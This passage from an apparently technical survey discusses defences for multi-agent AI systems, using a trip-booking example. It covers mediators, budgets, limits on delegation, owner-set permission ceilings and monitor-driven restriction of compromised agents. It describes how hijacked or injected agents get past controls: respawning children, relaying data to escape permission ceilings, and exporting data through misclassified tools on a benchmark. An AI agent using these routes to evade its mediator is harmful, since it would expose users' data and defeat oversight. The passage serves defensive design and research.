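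Zhu and Wang's remedy keeps the money reserved until there is reliable proof that the payment succeeded or can no longer happen. If neither proof ever arrives, the mediator writes the money off rather than releasing it after a set time. A firm limit therefore means that the traveller may be unable to spend money that nobody has charged. When Zhu and Wang simulated crashes, repeated messages and late payments, the system stayed within its budget. The method requires a trusted payment gateway that recognises a repeated request and can report reliably what happened to the first.

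They also consider a child that receives work from two agents. If both pass on a claim to the same 100 euros, the child has 100 euros to spend, not 200. The mediator has to track where each allowance came from, or it will count the same money twice.

Besides money, the budget in their system can limit paid searches, risky actions or disclosures to a particular recipient. A disclosure budget could enforce the children's shared limit on identifying information.

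### How far children may pass work on

If children can create children of their own, the number of agents grows quickly. When each agent may create f others and the chain may be d levels deep, the parent can have up to

f + f² + … + f^d

descendants. An example instruction in the AOS proposal allows each agent three. Two levels then give 12 descendants, and four levels give 120.

A limit on how many children can run at once doesn't stop a hijacked agent from ending one and creating another indefinitely. The mediator should also limit the total number of agents created for a task and reserve from that total, as it does with money. In Muruaga's system, a child inherits the amount its ancestors have already used, so an agent cannot reset the count by delegating work. But two children of the same parent start from the same amount, so the mediator still has to add up what they use.

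The trip needs only one level of delegation. If the ticket child needs help with alternative dates, it can ask the mediator for a second ticket child under the parent. The mediator then compares the new grant with the traveller's request and doesn't have to rely on a task description from an agent that has read fare pages.

The data may also belong to someone other than the user. The trip is for two adults, and the companion may let the traveller's agent use their passport number for the booking but not pass it along a chain of other agents. In most capability systems, whoever holds a permission decides how far to pass it on. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, propose that the data's owner set an upper limit instead.

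Their setting is a dataspace, in which companies exchange data under agreements that software enforces. One company lets another's agent read the public facts and quantities on a certificate of origin, a trade document that shows where goods come from. Any child of that agent may read only the public facts, only for customs clearance, and may not create children of its own. It also inherits duties such as anonymizing names. The system would therefore allow a child that checks customs codes but refuse one that looks up the buyer.

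A child cannot misreport its own depth, because the system counts the signatures in the chain it presents, which leads back to a key from the company's trusted connector. The owner can cut off every agent by cancelling the agreement, but stopping only one child requires changing it.

This ceiling limits what a child can request, but not what its parent tells it. The parent could look up the buyer with the data it already has and put the answer in the child's instructions. Lee and Lee say their design does not address such relaying or harmful combinations of permitted actions, and they have not evaluated the ceiling. A placeholder would protect the companion's passport number better, because the parent would not have the number to relay.

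### When an agent goes wrong during the run

DelegateGuard and AgentCap already block descendants when someone revokes a grant higher in the chain. But an attacker can take control of an agent while all the credentials below it remain valid, and it may take time for anyone to revoke them.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority an agent has received from the part it can use at the moment. For agent i at time t,

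Eᵢ(t) ⊆ Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the delegated limit and Eᵢ(t) is the authority the agent can use now. When a monitor reports a problem, the mediator can shrink Eᵢ(t) before the next action without changing any credential. If the agent recovers, Eᵢ(t) can grow again, but never beyond Dᵢ.

Reports affect agents in both directions along a chain. Suppose the ticket child has created a helper that can search for fares and hold seats. The policy requires the parent to be in good condition for a seat hold, but not for a search. Khan and Syed's worked cases then translate to the trip as follows:

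| Report | Effect on the helper |
|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | It can search and hold seats |
| The parent may be compromised | It can only search |
| The parent's status is missing or out of date | It can only search |
| The helper has read hostile text | It can no longer hold seats, and the mediator reviews what the ticket child may do with this search |
| The hotel child may be compromised | No change |

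After a serious report, the mediator can put the affected branch in "jail" mode, which permits only a short list of safe operations or none. Other branches continue as before.

This separation is less convincing when the parent is a language model. If the parent has read free text from the compromised helper, that text is in the context it uses for every branch, including the hotel booking. The mediator should then restrict the parent in every branch or restart it with a clean context. If the parent received only an offer number and a price, restricting one branch is more reasonable.

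Khan and Syed have not tested their model. It depends on another system to detect the compromise, and it neither stops actions already in progress nor reverses completed ones. Sharma and Shah recommend short-lived grants, a live check before high-risk actions, and a stated maximum delay before revocations take effect. When the mediator ends a branch, it should also keep money reserved for any payment in progress, because the airline can still charge the card after the child has stopped.

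### Whether the mediator becomes too large

These checks seem to conflict with the requirement that a mediator be small enough to verify. Ten children can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. If the mediator needed a rule for every group, there would be too many rules to write or review.

Muruaga's rules avoid this growth because they apply to types of action, so adding another ticket child requires no new rule. The benchmarks needed three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences in each area. The program normally decides in under a millisecond. One person can still review its 2,500 lines of code, although design review missed four defects in Jing's smaller gate.

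The short list moves some of the difficulty into deciding each action's type. On a third benchmark, 30 percent of the stealthy attacks succeeded because the classification treated two tools for exporting data as ordinary writing tools. Labeling those tools correctly would have stopped these attacks. The trip mediator can reduce this risk by offering fewer tools, which leaves fewer to misclassify.

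The mediator also has fewer combinations to track if it creates few children, ends each one promptly and gives them no shared storage. If it ends the ticket child and deletes that child's files before the booking child starts, only the ticket child's return value can affect the booking.

There is evidence that separation alone is not enough. *PiSAs* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that serve several users, found that dividing up the system or changing its memory moved privacy violations elsewhere instead of removing them. Those users had to exchange data to complete their tasks, whereas the ticket child and the adapter child have no reason to communicate. The trip is therefore an easier case, but the children still share a parent, a budget and perhaps a search company.

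Even after a child is ended early, the mediator has to keep a record of what the child spent, what each outside company received and which actions could still complete a prohibited combination. This record grows with every child, but the code that checks it can stay the same. The mediator still cannot detect whether the fare site and the adapter shop pass their data to the same advertising company, which could then match the dates with the address.
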